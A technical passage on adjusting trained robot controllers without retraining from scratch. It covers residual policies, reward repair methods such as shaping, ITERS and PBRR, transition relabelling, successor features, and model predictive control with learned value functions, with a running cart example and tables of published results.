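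The correction was trained in simulation with varied masses, friction and sensor errors, and with penalties for large or sudden corrections, then tested on the real arm. Under ordinary conditions, the corrected policy succeeded in all 90 trials and the base policy in 89. In harder trials, with unusual starting positions or angles, a shove during the movement, or a heavier and more slippery object, the corrected policy succeeded in all 40 and the base policy in 35. If the two were equally good, all five failures would come from the same policy only about 5 per cent of the time, so the improvement is probable but not certain. The corrected policy was also 7 to 18 per cent faster, with similar or lower peak forces.

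In *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (Gong, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the residual policy acts on a prediction of what the base action will do. A network turns the state x into a longer list of numbers z = g(x), chosen so that a simple linear rule predicts the next one:

z' = Az + Ba

The residual policy receives the predicted z' for the base action and outputs its correction. This use of linear rules to describe nonlinear motion comes from Koopman operator theory. The researchers compared it with a plain residual policy on simulated furniture assembly, using 1,024 attempts per result. They trained without disturbances but also tested the policies while disturbing the objects after each action:

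| Task and variation in starting positions | Plain correction: undisturbed / disturbed | With linear prediction: undisturbed / disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Table leg, low | 98% / 85% | 99% / 90% |
| Table leg, medium | 85% / 46% | 87% / 52% |
| Lamp, low | 87% / 61% | 90% / 63% |
| Lamp, medium | 52% / 30% | 74% / 39% |

The first difference without disturbances could be due to chance, but the improvement for the lamp with medium variation is substantial. These results come from each policy's best checkpoint, so they are somewhat optimistic. On the table leg, replacing the linear rule with an ordinary neural network made the corrections worse than the plain ones.

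Both kinds of correction succeeded much less often when the starting positions varied more than in training. On the table leg, success fell from 98 to 16 per cent for the plain correction and from 99 to 22 per cent with the linear prediction. Engineers therefore have to train on the range of situations the robot will meet, whichever network they freeze.

Jeon and colleagues added a residual policy to a planner that plans a humanoid's movements 100 times a second, using a simplified model that ignores collisions between the robot's own limbs. The residual policy learned to avoid these collisions and to walk on uneven ground where the planner alone soon failed. But its torques generally opposed the planner's, especially just before a foot landed. Engineers can still read the planner's prediction, but it no longer describes what the combined controller will do.

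Ma and colleagues also point to ResFiT, a method by Ankile and colleagues that has applied residual RL to a real humanoid robot with many joints. It uses a normalised critic and recorded demonstrations with reward labels.

### Correcting the actions or changing the weights

Setting λ to zero removes the correction and immediately restores the original policy. This is useful if someone repairs the cart's actuator, because the ideal gain then returns to 0.618, while the corrected policy would still use 0.781 and have a cost of 1.691 instead of 1.618. An engineer can also undo fine-tuning by restoring a saved copy of the policy, but λ can be changed gradually while the robot is running.

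Freezing the base policy doesn't prevent performance from dropping early in training. On an image-based task, a plain residual method without uncertainty estimates fell to zero success soon after training began, then later recovered. DPPO, which changes the base policy's weights, improved slowly but steadily. The uncertainty-guided method of Dodeja and colleagues avoided the early drop on this task when it used several base policies together, but it usually had a smaller drop on the other tasks.

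There is also no good evidence that corrections need less real data. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their method often takes hundreds of millions of interactions. At ten actions a second, even a hundred million would take 116 days, and Policy Decorator's million interactions would take 28 hours. As and colleagues fine-tuned a real arm in about ten minutes, though on a different task. A method that needs hundreds of millions of interactions has to train the correction in simulation, where it can learn to compensate for a fault only if the simulator includes that fault. For the weak cart, the engineer would first have to correct or randomise the actuator's strength in the simulator, and could then retrain the policy there instead of learning a correction.

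Some faults are too large for a small correction to fix. If a technician connects the cart's motor backwards, the base policy drives the cart away from its mark, and a 20 per cent correction can only make it leave more slowly. A correction can work only if the actions that would succeed lie within the authority limit, and the base policy's success rate is a poor guide to whether they do. In the furniture experiments, the base policy assembled the lamp in only about 6 per cent of attempts, but the plain correction raised this to 87 per cent, presumably because many of the failures were narrow misses. A better base policy still helps. Gong and colleagues found that corrections to a well-trained policy learned faster and ended with higher success than corrections to a barely trained one.

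Corrections also accumulate over a machine's life. Each one compensates for the errors of a particular base policy on a particular machine, so it may be wrong after either changes. Suppose a colleague retrains the cart's base policy to the ideal gain of 0.781 but leaves the old correction of 0.163 in place. The total gain becomes 0.944 and the cost 2.622, which loses almost three quarters of the improvement. If the engineer instead freezes the corrected policy and adds another correction, the robot has to run three networks, and the authority limits add up. It is therefore sensible to store each correction with the exact version of its base policy, and to retrain or remove it whenever that policy changes.

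## Changing the reward without starting again

If the training reward gives a lower score to a run the designers prefer than to the policy's own run, further training makes the policy better at the wrong task, and the engineer has to correct the reward. The old policy, the recorded transitions and the value function can still be useful, though the value function needs the most care.

### Additions that leave the goal unchanged

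An obvious repair is to add a term to the reward, but some terms have no effect on which policy is best. In potential-based shaping, the engineer chooses a function Φ that scores states, called the potential, and adds to each step from s to s' the amount

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these amounts is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (This assumes that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, so that the last term shrinks to zero.) The starting state fixes Φ(s₀) before the policy does anything, so the returns of all policies change by the same amount. Likewise, Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from the value of every action leaves the best action in place.

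Suppose again that the designers want the weak cart to reach its mark in a single step. The engineer adds a bonus of 10 for each unit of distance covered towards the mark, which corresponds to the potential −10|x|. Both runs earn a total bonus of 10, the one-step run all at once and the policy's run over several steps. The bonus lowers the cost of the one-step run from 5 to −5 and that of the policy's run from 2.645 to −7.355, so the policy's run still costs 2.355 less.

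Shaping of this kind can speed up learning, because the policy gets a signal long before it reaches the goal. It works even if the potential changes during training. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) uses γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s), whose terms cancel in the same way. But shaping cannot by itself repair a wrong goal, because a repair has to change the returns of some policies more than others.

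### Marking unwanted behaviour

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that potential-based shaping could not fix. A robot on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each step forward and loses nothing for turning. It learns to turn on the spot forever. After four right-angle turns it returns to its starting state, and without discounting, potential differences add up to zero around any closed loop.

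Their method, ITERS, is also called reward shaping, but its added term is meant to change the best policy. It repeats five steps:

1. Train the policy for 10,000 or 20,000 steps and show a person its ten highest-scoring runs.
2. The person marks where an unwanted stretch of behaviour starts and ends. They can also explain the mark by naming a feature, some actions or a simple rule.
3. A program makes 10,000 variants of the marked stretch. It keeps the parts named in the explanation and randomises the rest.
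4. A neural network learns to predict how often the person has marked a given stretch.
5. Training resumes with the original reward minus λ times this prediction. (The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty.)

The explanations let the network learn a lot from a few marks. If a driver dislikes frequent lane changes, the variants keep the car's sideways position and randomise everything else, so the network learns that the speeds of nearby cars don't matter.

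| Task | What the reward left out | Rounds | Average number of marks | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | A cost for turning | 50 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Motorway driving | A penalty for changing lanes | 50 | 123 | 2 |
| Stock ordering | The delivery charge | 30 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

With these settings, the policies on the grid and in the ordering task matched ones trained on the true reward, and the car changed lanes about as rarely as one trained that way. However, the "person" was a program that applied a fixed rule and never made a mistake. Gajcin and colleagues leave a study with people for future work. They chose λ by hand. On the motorway, values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak, while on the grid, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, perhaps because it penalised good actions too.

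*IR³* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes a way to avoid choosing λ. The engineer sets a limit on the unwanted behaviour, and λ rises while the behaviour exceeds the limit and falls once it is back within it. The same rule could work for a controller when the designers can state a limit, such as two lane changes in five steps.

The ITERS penalty also depends on several past steps. In the ordering task, the policy's only input is the current stock, which doesn't show whether it has already ordered five times that week. The policy still learned well, but on a harder task the engineer should add such a count to the observations. Otherwise the critic must assign the same value to situations that lead to different penalties.

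### Comparing pairs of runs

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people only which of two runs is better. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. PBRR learns a correction g(s, a, s') from these comparisons, adds it to the original reward and repeats the cycle.

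A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to preferences:

probability that a person prefers run 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two runs. The one-step run of the weak cart has a return of −5 and the policy's run has −2.645, so the original reward implies that the designers would choose the one-step run only 9 per cent of the time. If they choose it consistently, g has to close the gap.

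It could do so by raising the return of the preferred run or by lowering the return of the rejected one. PBRR favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous to some bad behaviour. Its training loss therefore has three terms:

- the usual penalty for disagreeing with people's choices
- a penalty on g for both runs of a pair that the original reward already ranks correctly
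- a penalty on g for the preferred run of a pair that the original reward ranks wrongly.

The last two fade over successive rounds, in case the original reward was too harsh rather than too generous. The cart's original reward was too harsh, because a reward that favors arriving in one step should penalize a hard push less.

The tests covered motorway traffic, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and a grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. In each, the original reward had a known flaw. The insulin reward, for example, gave the cost of treatment more weight than the patient's health. After two corrections, PBRR did substantially better than all the competing methods on three of the tasks and matched the best of them on traffic. The three included the insulin task, even though its original reward penalised good treatment too heavily. PBRR's policies outperformed the reference policy on all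 four tasks.

Without the two extra penalties, training was much less stable, and the correction raised the reward for the reference policy's mistakes because they occurred in runs that people preferred.

A program with access to the true reward generated all the preferences, and each result is an average over three random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes preferences without errors, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. In the experiments, though, PBRR matched or beat the other methods even when the reference policy was random.

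A repaired reward can still fail with further training. When the researchers trained longer on the repaired rewards, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. An engineer who trains past the point where people last compared runs should therefore ask for new comparisons.

### Situations the designers never considered

People can mark or compare only behaviour that has happened. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses situations that were missing from training. It treats the written reward as evidence about what the designers want, and interprets it in light of the environment they wrote it for.

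The method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return of the policy trained on the written reward)

where β measures how carefully they chose. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

For the cart with a full-strength actuator, suppose the designers could have written an effort weight of 1 or 4, and both are equally likely to be the true weight. They wrote 1. If the true weight is 1, writing 1 gives a cost of 1.618 and writing 4 gives 1.834. If the true weight is 4, writing 1 gives a cost of 2.960 and writing 4 gives 2.562. With β = 10, the designers would write 1 about 90 per cent of the time if the true weight is 1, and about 2 per cent of the time if it is 4. Seeing that they wrote 1 therefore raises the probability that the true weight is 1 from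 50 to 98 per cent.

Suppose the cart moves to a building with wet patches on the floor. The training track was dry, and the written reward doesn't mention water. Whether the true penalty for crossing a wet patch is 0 or 10, the written reward would have produced the same behaviour on the dry track, so it gives no evidence about that penalty. A planner that took the reward literally would drive through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan cautiously across the rewards that remain possible, and a planner that prepared for the worst of these would accept any detour with a penalty below 10.

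*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on this method by asking a person to choose between candidate rewards. Gajcin and colleagues object that the person has to know every component of the reward in advance and understand its effect on behaviour. Likewise, the cautious cart can represent uncertainty about the penalty for wet floors only if "wet floor" is already on its list of features.

The inference also requires knowing how the policy behaved when the designers judged it. If they judged it in the simulator, the engineer can reproduce that behaviour exactly, so the simulator's errors do not harm the inference. If they judged it on the real machine and the inference uses simulated behaviour, wrong dynamics cause the same problem as in inverse reinforcement learning.

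### Keeping the reward as a separate, editable part

ITERS and PBRR use neural networks for their corrections, so the corrections are hard to interpret, and a change meant for one situation can affect others. Malomgré and Simoens propose learning the reward from expert data without training a policy at the same time, so that people can inspect the reward, correct it and reuse it with a different controller.

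Malomgré and Simoens describe several ways to edit a learned reward. An engineer can pass its score through an adjustable function, which changes how strongly the reward responds everywhere, or add examples of bad states to correct the reward in one region. Edits stay local in a model that scores a state by its nearest recorded examples, but such models struggle when the state has many variables. Deep networks generalise better, but editing them can damage what they learned elsewhere. Malomgré and Simoens therefore want every edit to pass two automated checks before a person approves it: a search for new faults near the change and a test on behaviour known to be good.

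This is a proposal from a conference track for "blue sky" ideas, and it doesn't show that edits to a large reward model stay local.

### Relabelling the recorded transitions

A stored transition contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Of these, only the reward depends on what the designers want. If the new reward is a function of the recorded state, action and next state, a program can recompute it for the whole replay buffer without collecting new data. All the old data remain valid if the dynamics were right, but recomputing rewards can't correct the wrong next states in transitions from a faulty simulator.

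Relabelling requires the log to contain the quantities that the new reward depends on. An engineer cannot add a penalty for loud footsteps if nobody recorded the sound or the speed of the feet. A penalty that depends on several steps, as in ITERS, requires transitions stored in order. The data cover only what earlier policies did, so a new reward that favours very different behaviour may require new runs.

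The critic is harder to update than the buffer because its estimates are sums of old rewards. Suppose the cart's actuator has full strength and the designers cut the weight on effort from 1 to 0.25. The old policy's total penalty from x = 1 falls from 1.618 to 1.283, but the critic still predicts 1.618. The best gain is now 0.828, which gives a total penalty of 1.207.

If the engineer applies the new action penalty only to new transitions and half of the buffer keeps its old labels, the critic learns an average penalty weight of 0.625. The actor then settles at a gain of 0.697, which is too low for the new reward. The engineer should therefore relabel the whole buffer and train the critic on it before updating the actor.

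### Changing the reward in stages on a real cart-pole

*NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) changed the reward several times during a single training run on real hardware. The controller drives a cart along a rail to swing up a pole hanging from it and balance the pole upright. The critic estimates the future cost of each available motor command, and the controller picks the command with the lowest estimate. Because there is no separate actor, correcting the critic's estimates also corrects the policy.

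They started from a policy that balanced the pole after 134 episodes of training, and recomputed the costs of all stored transitions at every change. In the table, the target zone is the range of angles around upright in which the controller does not incur the normal cost per step.

| Episode | Change | Steps until the pole stays up | Average angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | Original policy | 71.4 | 1.24° |
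| 134 | 33 motor commands instead of 3, no training | 64.2 | 0.77° |
| 136 | No cost in the target zone, constant cost outside | 54.4 | 0.85° |
| 179 | Small cost for tilting inside the zone | 70.2 | 0.93° |
| 224 | Zone narrowed from about 66° to 26° on each side, γ raised from 0.98 to 0.999 | 76.0 | 0.84° |
| 280 | Zone narrowed to about 2.6° | 50.4 | 0.60° |
| 341 | Small cost for any movement | 46.2 | 0.54° |

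The first new cost function did not reward holding the pole more upright once it was inside the wide target zone, so the balance slowly deteriorated. Lange and colleagues noticed this after about ten episodes and added the cost for tilting. They then relabelled the roughly 4,000 transitions collected under the flawed cost and trained the critic on them for 40 passes before the cart moved again.

The final policy was much better than the original, but the cost changes account for only part of the improvement. The largest single reduction in error came from adding motor commands, before any change to the cost. The learning rate and γ also changed along the way, and the policy had more data at each stage. In a separate run with the original cost and only three commands, the best policy reached an error of 0.80°. No run continued with 33 commands and the original cost, which would have been the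 fairest comparison. Lange and colleagues repeated the process once, making similar changes together and using even stronger motor commands, and the pole stayed up after 36 steps.

They also tried a nearly opposite task, bringing a swinging pole to rest in its hanging position. They relabelled the data from the first 134 episodes and trained a new network for 40 passes without running the cart. The new network damped the swing within a few oscillations. For a small change of reward, they recommend continuing with the existing network. When the task reverses, keeping only the data and training a new network is faster and more reliable.

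In two of three runs that trained without the machine on the original task, the policy got worse again after enough passes. The critic's estimates could help the engineer decide when to start testing but not which version was best, so the engineer still needs some test runs on the machine.

### A stricter reward for a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues trained controllers in simulation for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The controllers set the voltages of 19 magnetic circuits 10,000 times a second. In one task, they had to place two "X-points", which determine the plasma's shape, and bring them close together.

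The researchers trained a policy with a forgiving reward and then continued with a stricter one. The stricter reward halved the position error at which this part of the reward fell to a tenth of its maximum. They also trained some policies for longer with the old reward, to separate the effect of the new reward from that of extra training. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Training | X-point error | Shape error | Error in plasma current |
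|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving reward | 0.669 cm | 1.122 cm | 0.848% |
| Forgiving reward, trained longer | 0.541 cm | 0.723 cm | 0.502% |
| Forgiving, then strict | 0.289 cm | 0.845 cm | 0.717% |
| Strict from the start | 1.199 cm | 4.536 cm | 6.143% |

Changing the reward reduced the error it targeted by much more than longer training did. The other two errors were slightly higher than with longer training alone, possibly by chance. Training with the strict reward from the start failed because that reward is close to zero unless the X-points are already nearly right, so an untrained policy gets little guidance on how to improve. A policy trained with the forgiving reward is already close enough to learn from the strict one.

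Tightening the reward gradually worked less well. On a simpler task, a gradual schedule gave a shape error of 0.490 cm, compared with 0.567 cm for the original reward and 0.201 cm for a strict reward throughout. Tracey and colleagues did not relabel the stored transitions, and they suspect that the critic did not adapt quickly enough to the changing reward. This explanation remains a guess, because exploration also shrank during training and they did not test a version with relabelled transitions.

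Results on the real tokamak were mixed. On the simpler task, the strict reward cut the simulated shape error from 0.350 to 0.178 cm, but the error on the machine was higher than with the ordinary reward (0.863 cm compared with 0.698 cm). The controller for the X-point task cut the error from an older controller's 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm, but lost control of the plasma after 0.58 seconds. Each figure comes from one experiment. Once the simulator's errors dominate, a stricter reward may fit the policy more closely to the simulator without improving accuracy on the machine.

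### Successor features

Sometimes the designers only want to change the weights of quantities that the reward already counts. An engineer who has prepared for this can compute the new values of an old policy without training the critic again. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of recorded quantities, called features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w·φ

The weights are constant, so in the value of an action under a fixed policy π they can come outside the sum of rewards:

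Q(s, a) = E[w·φ₀ + γw·φ₁ + γ²w·φ₂ + …] = w·E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = w·ψ(s, a)

In this line the subscripts of φ count time steps. The vector ψ(s, a) contains the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature after taking a in s and then following π. They satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s', π(s'))]

An ordinary critic algorithm can therefore learn them, with one output for each feature. CrystalBox uses the same split to explain decisions, but here the purpose is to evaluate the policy under new weights.

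For the cart with a full-strength actuator, the features are x² and u². Starting from x = 1, the old policy's totals are 1.171 for x² and 0.447 for u², which add up to the earlier cost of 1.618. With a weight of 0.25 on effort, the cost is 1.171 + 0.25 × 0.447 = 1.283, as before.

This evaluates the old policy correctly but doesn't improve it. The controller can improve on it by choosing the action with the best new value at each step. For the cart, this means minimising x² + 0.25u² + 1.283(x + u)², which gives a gain of 0.837 and a cost of 1.207. This single calculation achieves more than 99 per cent of the improvement that full retraining would.

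Successor features depend on the simulator's dynamics as well as the policy. On the weak cart, the same policy's true totals are 1.914 and 0.731, so the simulator's totals are both about 39 per cent too low. The two errors match only because this policy's push is always the same multiple of the distance. On a more complex machine, the errors would usually differ between features and between states, so no single factor could correct them. An engineer whose simulator had the wrong dynamics therefore usually has to relearn the totals from real data.

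### Choosing among stored policies

If the engineer has kept several policies with their successor features, the controller can choose among them at every state. Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. From the depot, policy A makes 10 deliveries and uses 8 units of energy, while policy B makes 6 deliveries and uses 2 units.

| Weights on deliveries and energy | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
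| (1, −0.5) | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| (1, −1.5) | 10 − 12 = −2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

Policy B becomes better than policy A once the penalty for a unit of energy exceeds two thirds of the reward for a delivery. Finding this out takes two multiplications per policy and no training.

The best policy can also change during a run. Suppose the robot is already at the top of a hill. From there, A would use 1 unit of energy to make 5 more deliveries, and B would use 1 unit to make 3. At the higher energy price, A is worth 3.5 and B is worth 1.5, so the robot should follow A.

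Generalised policy improvement makes this choice for every state:

π'(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ w·ψᵢ(s, a)

where i runs over the stored policies. Barreto and colleagues introduced this use of successor features in 2017. With exact totals, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. To see why, let Q_max(s, a) be the highest of the stored policies' values for an action. Taking a and then choosing the best action under Q_max is worth at least r + γQᵢ(s', πᵢ(s')) on average, for every stored policy i. This average is exactly Qᵢ(s, a). Acting on Q_max for one more step therefore never lowers the value, and repeating the argument for all later steps gives the result.

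The new policy is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the best stored one. Suppose a third route, which isn't stored, would make 8 deliveries for 3 units of energy. With weights (1, −1), it would be worth 5, while A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. The robot is guaranteed at least 4. It might find the better route by combining parts of A and B, but it might not. Policies trained under similar weights are therefore poor preparation for a large change of priorities.

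The reward also has to be a weighted sum of the chosen features. If footstep noise isn't one of them, no choice of weights can make a robot dog quieter. If the missing feature can be computed from the log, and the logged data cover what a stored policy does, the engineer can learn the feature's totals for that policy from the old data. Otherwise, the engineer has to run the robot again and record the noise with a microphone.

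Many practical reward changes don't fit this form. Tracey and colleagues combine the parts of their reward with a formula that can give most of the weight to whichever part is currently worst, so the weights change from step to step. Lange and colleagues narrowed a target zone from within 66° of upright to within 2.6°, and the time spent in the narrower zone can't be calculated from the total time spent in the wider one. They also raised γ, which changes every discounted total. Relabelling still works in these cases, but successor features do not.

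### Adapting to a new goal without training

Some recent methods try to produce a suitable policy for a new reward immediately, which researchers call zero-shot adaptation. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, extend the idea behind successor features from the critic to the actor. Their networks learn a set of value components yₖ and a matching set of action components Yₖ. A description of the goal, g, determines how strongly each pair counts:

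Q(s, a, g) = Σ Gₖ(g) yₖ(s, a)

action = Σ Gₖ(g) Yₖ(s)

For a new goal, one calculation gives new coefficients Gₖ, and everything else stays frozen. Unlike successor features, the components don't require the engineer to say in advance which quantities make up the reward.

Capone and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in eight directions, 45° apart, and then tested it on directions in between. Without further training, it walked only slightly less well in the new directions than in the old ones and remained competitive with other methods. Using the same coefficients for the actor and the critic worked about as well as learning them separately. The researchers could also keep the components frozen and adjust only the coefficients from the rewards the robot received:

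G ← G + α × (r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)) × y(s, a)

where α is a learning rate. This changes a short list of numbers instead of a whole network, and the robot adapted to changes of direction while it was walking.

The new directions were never more than 22.5° from a practised one, and walking between two directions is a natural blend of both. Blending actions works less well in other tasks. If one action component steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average hits the obstacle. Generalised policy improvement avoids this by evaluating each action and choosing one. The guarantee for generalised policy improvement doesn't cover the blended policy, because the value components were learned together with other blends.

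The tokamak controllers, which receive the desired plasma shape as an input, give some idea of how quickly zero-shot performance declines as the target moves. When Tracey and colleagues moved the target down in simulation without retraining, the score out of 100 fell from 98.5 to 97.3 for a 2 cm shift, to 84.7 for 10 cm and to 33.5 for 20 cm. Fine-tuning the old policy and critic clearly sped up learning for the 2 cm shift, and did so in two of three runs for the 10 cm shift. For the 20 cm shift, it seemed to do worse than training from scratch.

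## Adjusting a controller that plans with its value function

An MPC controller can use a trained value function to score the state in which each planned sequence of actions ends. An engineer can change such a controller without retraining by editing its model or its costs, but the value function may not match the edited model or costs.

### Lookahead with a learned end score

Let c(x, u) be the cost of a step, f(x, u) the next state that the model predicts, and V the learned value function, expressed as a cost. With ℓ steps of lookahead, the controller starts from the present state x₀ and finds the actions u₀, u₁, … that minimise

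c(x₀, u₀) + γc(x₁, u₁) + … + γ^(ℓ−1) c(x_(ℓ−1), u_(ℓ−1)) + γ^ℓ V(x_ℓ)

where each new state comes from the model, x₁ = f(x₀, u₀) and so on. It applies only u₀ and plans again from the next state. The plan can also have to satisfy constraints, such as a limit on motor torque.

The engineer can edit each part separately, but V still summarises a future in which none of the other parts had changed:

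| Part edited | Example | What the old V gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The motor has weakened | It assumes a full-strength motor after the last planned step |
| Stage cost | Effort has become more expensive | It adds up later effort at the old price |
| Constraints | A corridor is now closed | It may favour a state because the way on led through that corridor |

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of MPC and RL as nearly complementary. MPC suits machines with a usable model but little data, while RL suits problems where engineers can generate a lot of data. RL also struggles to guarantee that a plan respects its constraints. MPC can guarantee this, but only as far as its model is right.

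### A correct model with a stale value function

Suppose system identification shows that the cart's actuator has half its assumed strength. The engineer changes the planner's model to x + 0.5u but keeps the old value function, 1.618x². With one step of lookahead, the controller then does the same calculation that made the actor worse after a single critic pass on real data. Correcting the model therefore makes the controller worse, lowering the gain to 0.576 and raising the real cost from 2.645 to 2.701.

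The old value function scores the rest of the task as if the motor had full strength. The planner therefore treats the motor as weak for one step and strong afterwards, so its best plan is to push gently now and leave more of the distance for later. At the next step the motor is still weak, and the planner puts off the work again. The controller did better before the correction, when the model and the value function were wrong in the same way.

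A second step of lookahead delays the motor's imagined recovery by one step. The gain rises to 0.700 and the cost falls to 2.580, which is lower than the cost with no adjustment. A third step eliminates nearly all of the avoidable loss.

Lookahead does not always dilute errors this fast. Each step of planning is an application of Bellman's equation, which is certain to shrink the largest error only by the factor γ. With γ = 0.99, ten steps could leave 90 per cent of it. (An error that is the same in every state does no harm, because it doesn't change which action is best.)

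An outdated value function can also be good enough for planning. In the earlier example where the designers cut the full-strength cart's effort weight to 0.25, one step of lookahead with the new weight and the old value function, 1.618x², gives a cost of 1.209, almost the minimum of 1.207.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) treats one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method for solving Bellman's equation. This explains why planning with a poor value function often works well, and when it fails.

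For the weak cart, write the value function as Kx². One application of Bellman's equation turns K into

F(K) = 1 + K / (1 + 0.25K)

and the optimal value satisfies K = F(K), which gives 2.562. Newton's method solves such an equation by replacing the curve F with its tangent at the current guess. At K = 1.618, the curve has height 2.152 and slope 0.507, so the tangent equation is

K = 2.152 + 0.507(K − 1.618)

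For any fixed gain k, one step of Bellman's equation gives 1 + k² + (1 − 0.5k)²K, which is a straight line in K. Setting that line equal to K gives the cost of using the gain forever. The planner picks the gain whose line is lowest at K = 1.618, and this line is the tangent to the curve there. Setting the tangent equal to K therefore gives K = 2.701, which is exactly the real cost of the one-step planner.

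Near the solution, a Newton step leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the one it started with. Extra steps of lookahead improve the starting point before the Newton step happens:

| End score and lookahead | Effective starting K | Error at the start | Gain | Real cost | Excess over the best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value, 1 step | 1.618 | 0.944 | 0.576 | 2.701 | 0.139 |
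| Old value, 2 steps | 2.152 | 0.410 | 0.700 | 2.580 | 0.019 |
| Old value, 3 steps | 2.399 | 0.162 | 0.750 | 2.564 | 0.003 |
| Old policy re-evaluated on the weak cart, 1 step | 2.645 | 0.083 | 0.796 | 2.562 | 0.0006 |

The first row is a success for a Newton step, because the error shrinks to about a seventh. But the old policy's cost was only 0.083 above the best. A Newton step should produce a policy much better than the value function it started from, but that policy may still be worse than the one the engineer already had.

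Values that are too high raise the cost less than values that are too low, because the curve F flattens as K grows. Starting 0.944 above the correct value instead of below it would give a cost of 2.615. This helps explain the good result after the change in the penalty on effort, where the old values were too high.

Bertsekas's account depends on the model being right and on the controller carrying out the first minimisation accurately. Accuracy matters there because only the first step of lookahead is the Newton step. Later steps prepare its starting point, so they can be cruder. In a system with random disturbances, for example, he recommends averaging over the possible disturbances in the first step and using typical values after that.

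The starting point must also be close enough to the solution. On level ground, any positive K gives the cart a stable gain. But suppose the weak cart is on a hump that multiplies its distance from the mark by 1.5 at every step, so x' = 1.5x + 0.5u. One-step lookahead then moves it from x to 1.5x / (1 + 0.25K), which is closer to the mark only if K is above 2. With the old K of 1.618, the cart moves to 1.068x at each step and slowly gets farther from the mark. Two-step lookahead raises the effective K to 3.592, so the cart moves to 0.790x at each step and approaches the mark.

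Bertsekas even calls offline training secondary to the online step. His main evidence is that AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, plays much better when it searches ahead than when its trained network picks the moves alone. However, as Bertsekas points out, the rules of chess are known exactly and never change. With a robot, the error may have been in the model used for planning.

### Refreshing the value function first

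The last row of the table suggests that it is better to evaluate the old policy in the corrected model before planning with that model, and then to use the result as the end score. Bertsekas calls this method rollout. The controller can calculate the score while it runs by simulating the old policy from each candidate next state, or the engineer can retrain the critic on such simulations in advance.

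If the model is correct and the evaluation exact, the rollout policy is at least as good as the old one from every state, because one-step rollout is generalised policy improvement with a single stored policy. This guarantee doesn't apply to the stale value function, because 1.618x² isn't the real cost of any policy on the weak cart.

Bertsekas recommends rollout for machines whose parameters change during operation and illustrates it with a system like the cart. The policy is optimal for an actuator strength of 2 and an effort weight of 0.5, and then one of the two changes. If the strength falls to 1, his formulas give a cost of 1.580 for the unchanged policy, 1.368 for one-step rollout and 1.366 for the new optimum. He assumes that the controller detects the change at once and measures it correctly, so an engineer still has to supply a way to do both.

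### The right actions from a wrong model

Sometimes nobody can correct the model, perhaps because the planner needs a simple one to run in time. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a planner with a wrong model can still produce the best policy for the real machine if its costs change in the right way. Let Q* and V* be the optimal values on the real machine, again expressed as costs, and let ŝ' be the next state that the wrong model predicts. The modified stage cost is

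ĉ(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(ŝ')]

and the end score is V*. In the total cost of a plan, each V* that one step subtracts cancels against a later term, leaving

Q*(s₀, a₀) + γA*(ŝ₁, a₁) + γ²A*(ŝ₂, a₂) + …

up to the last planned action. Here A* = Q* − V* is the extra cost of an action compared with the best one, so it is never negative, and the best policy makes it zero in every state. The plan therefore costs least if a₀ is the best real action, wherever the wrong model says the machine will go next. The result holds for any horizon and also when the real machine is random and the model is not.

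The theorem makes strong assumptions. V* has to stay finite along the path that the wrong model predicts under the best policy. If the planner uses a very long horizon and drops the end score, the discounted value at the end of that path must also shrink to zero. Gros and Zanon give an example where this value doesn't shrink to zero. The real system is s' = s + a with a best gain of 0.5, but the model predicts 2s + a, so under the best policy the model's state grows by half at each step. A standard solver, which only returns gains that keep the model stable, gives 4/3. On the real system, the total cost from s = 1 is 5.125 with this gain and 2 with the best one.

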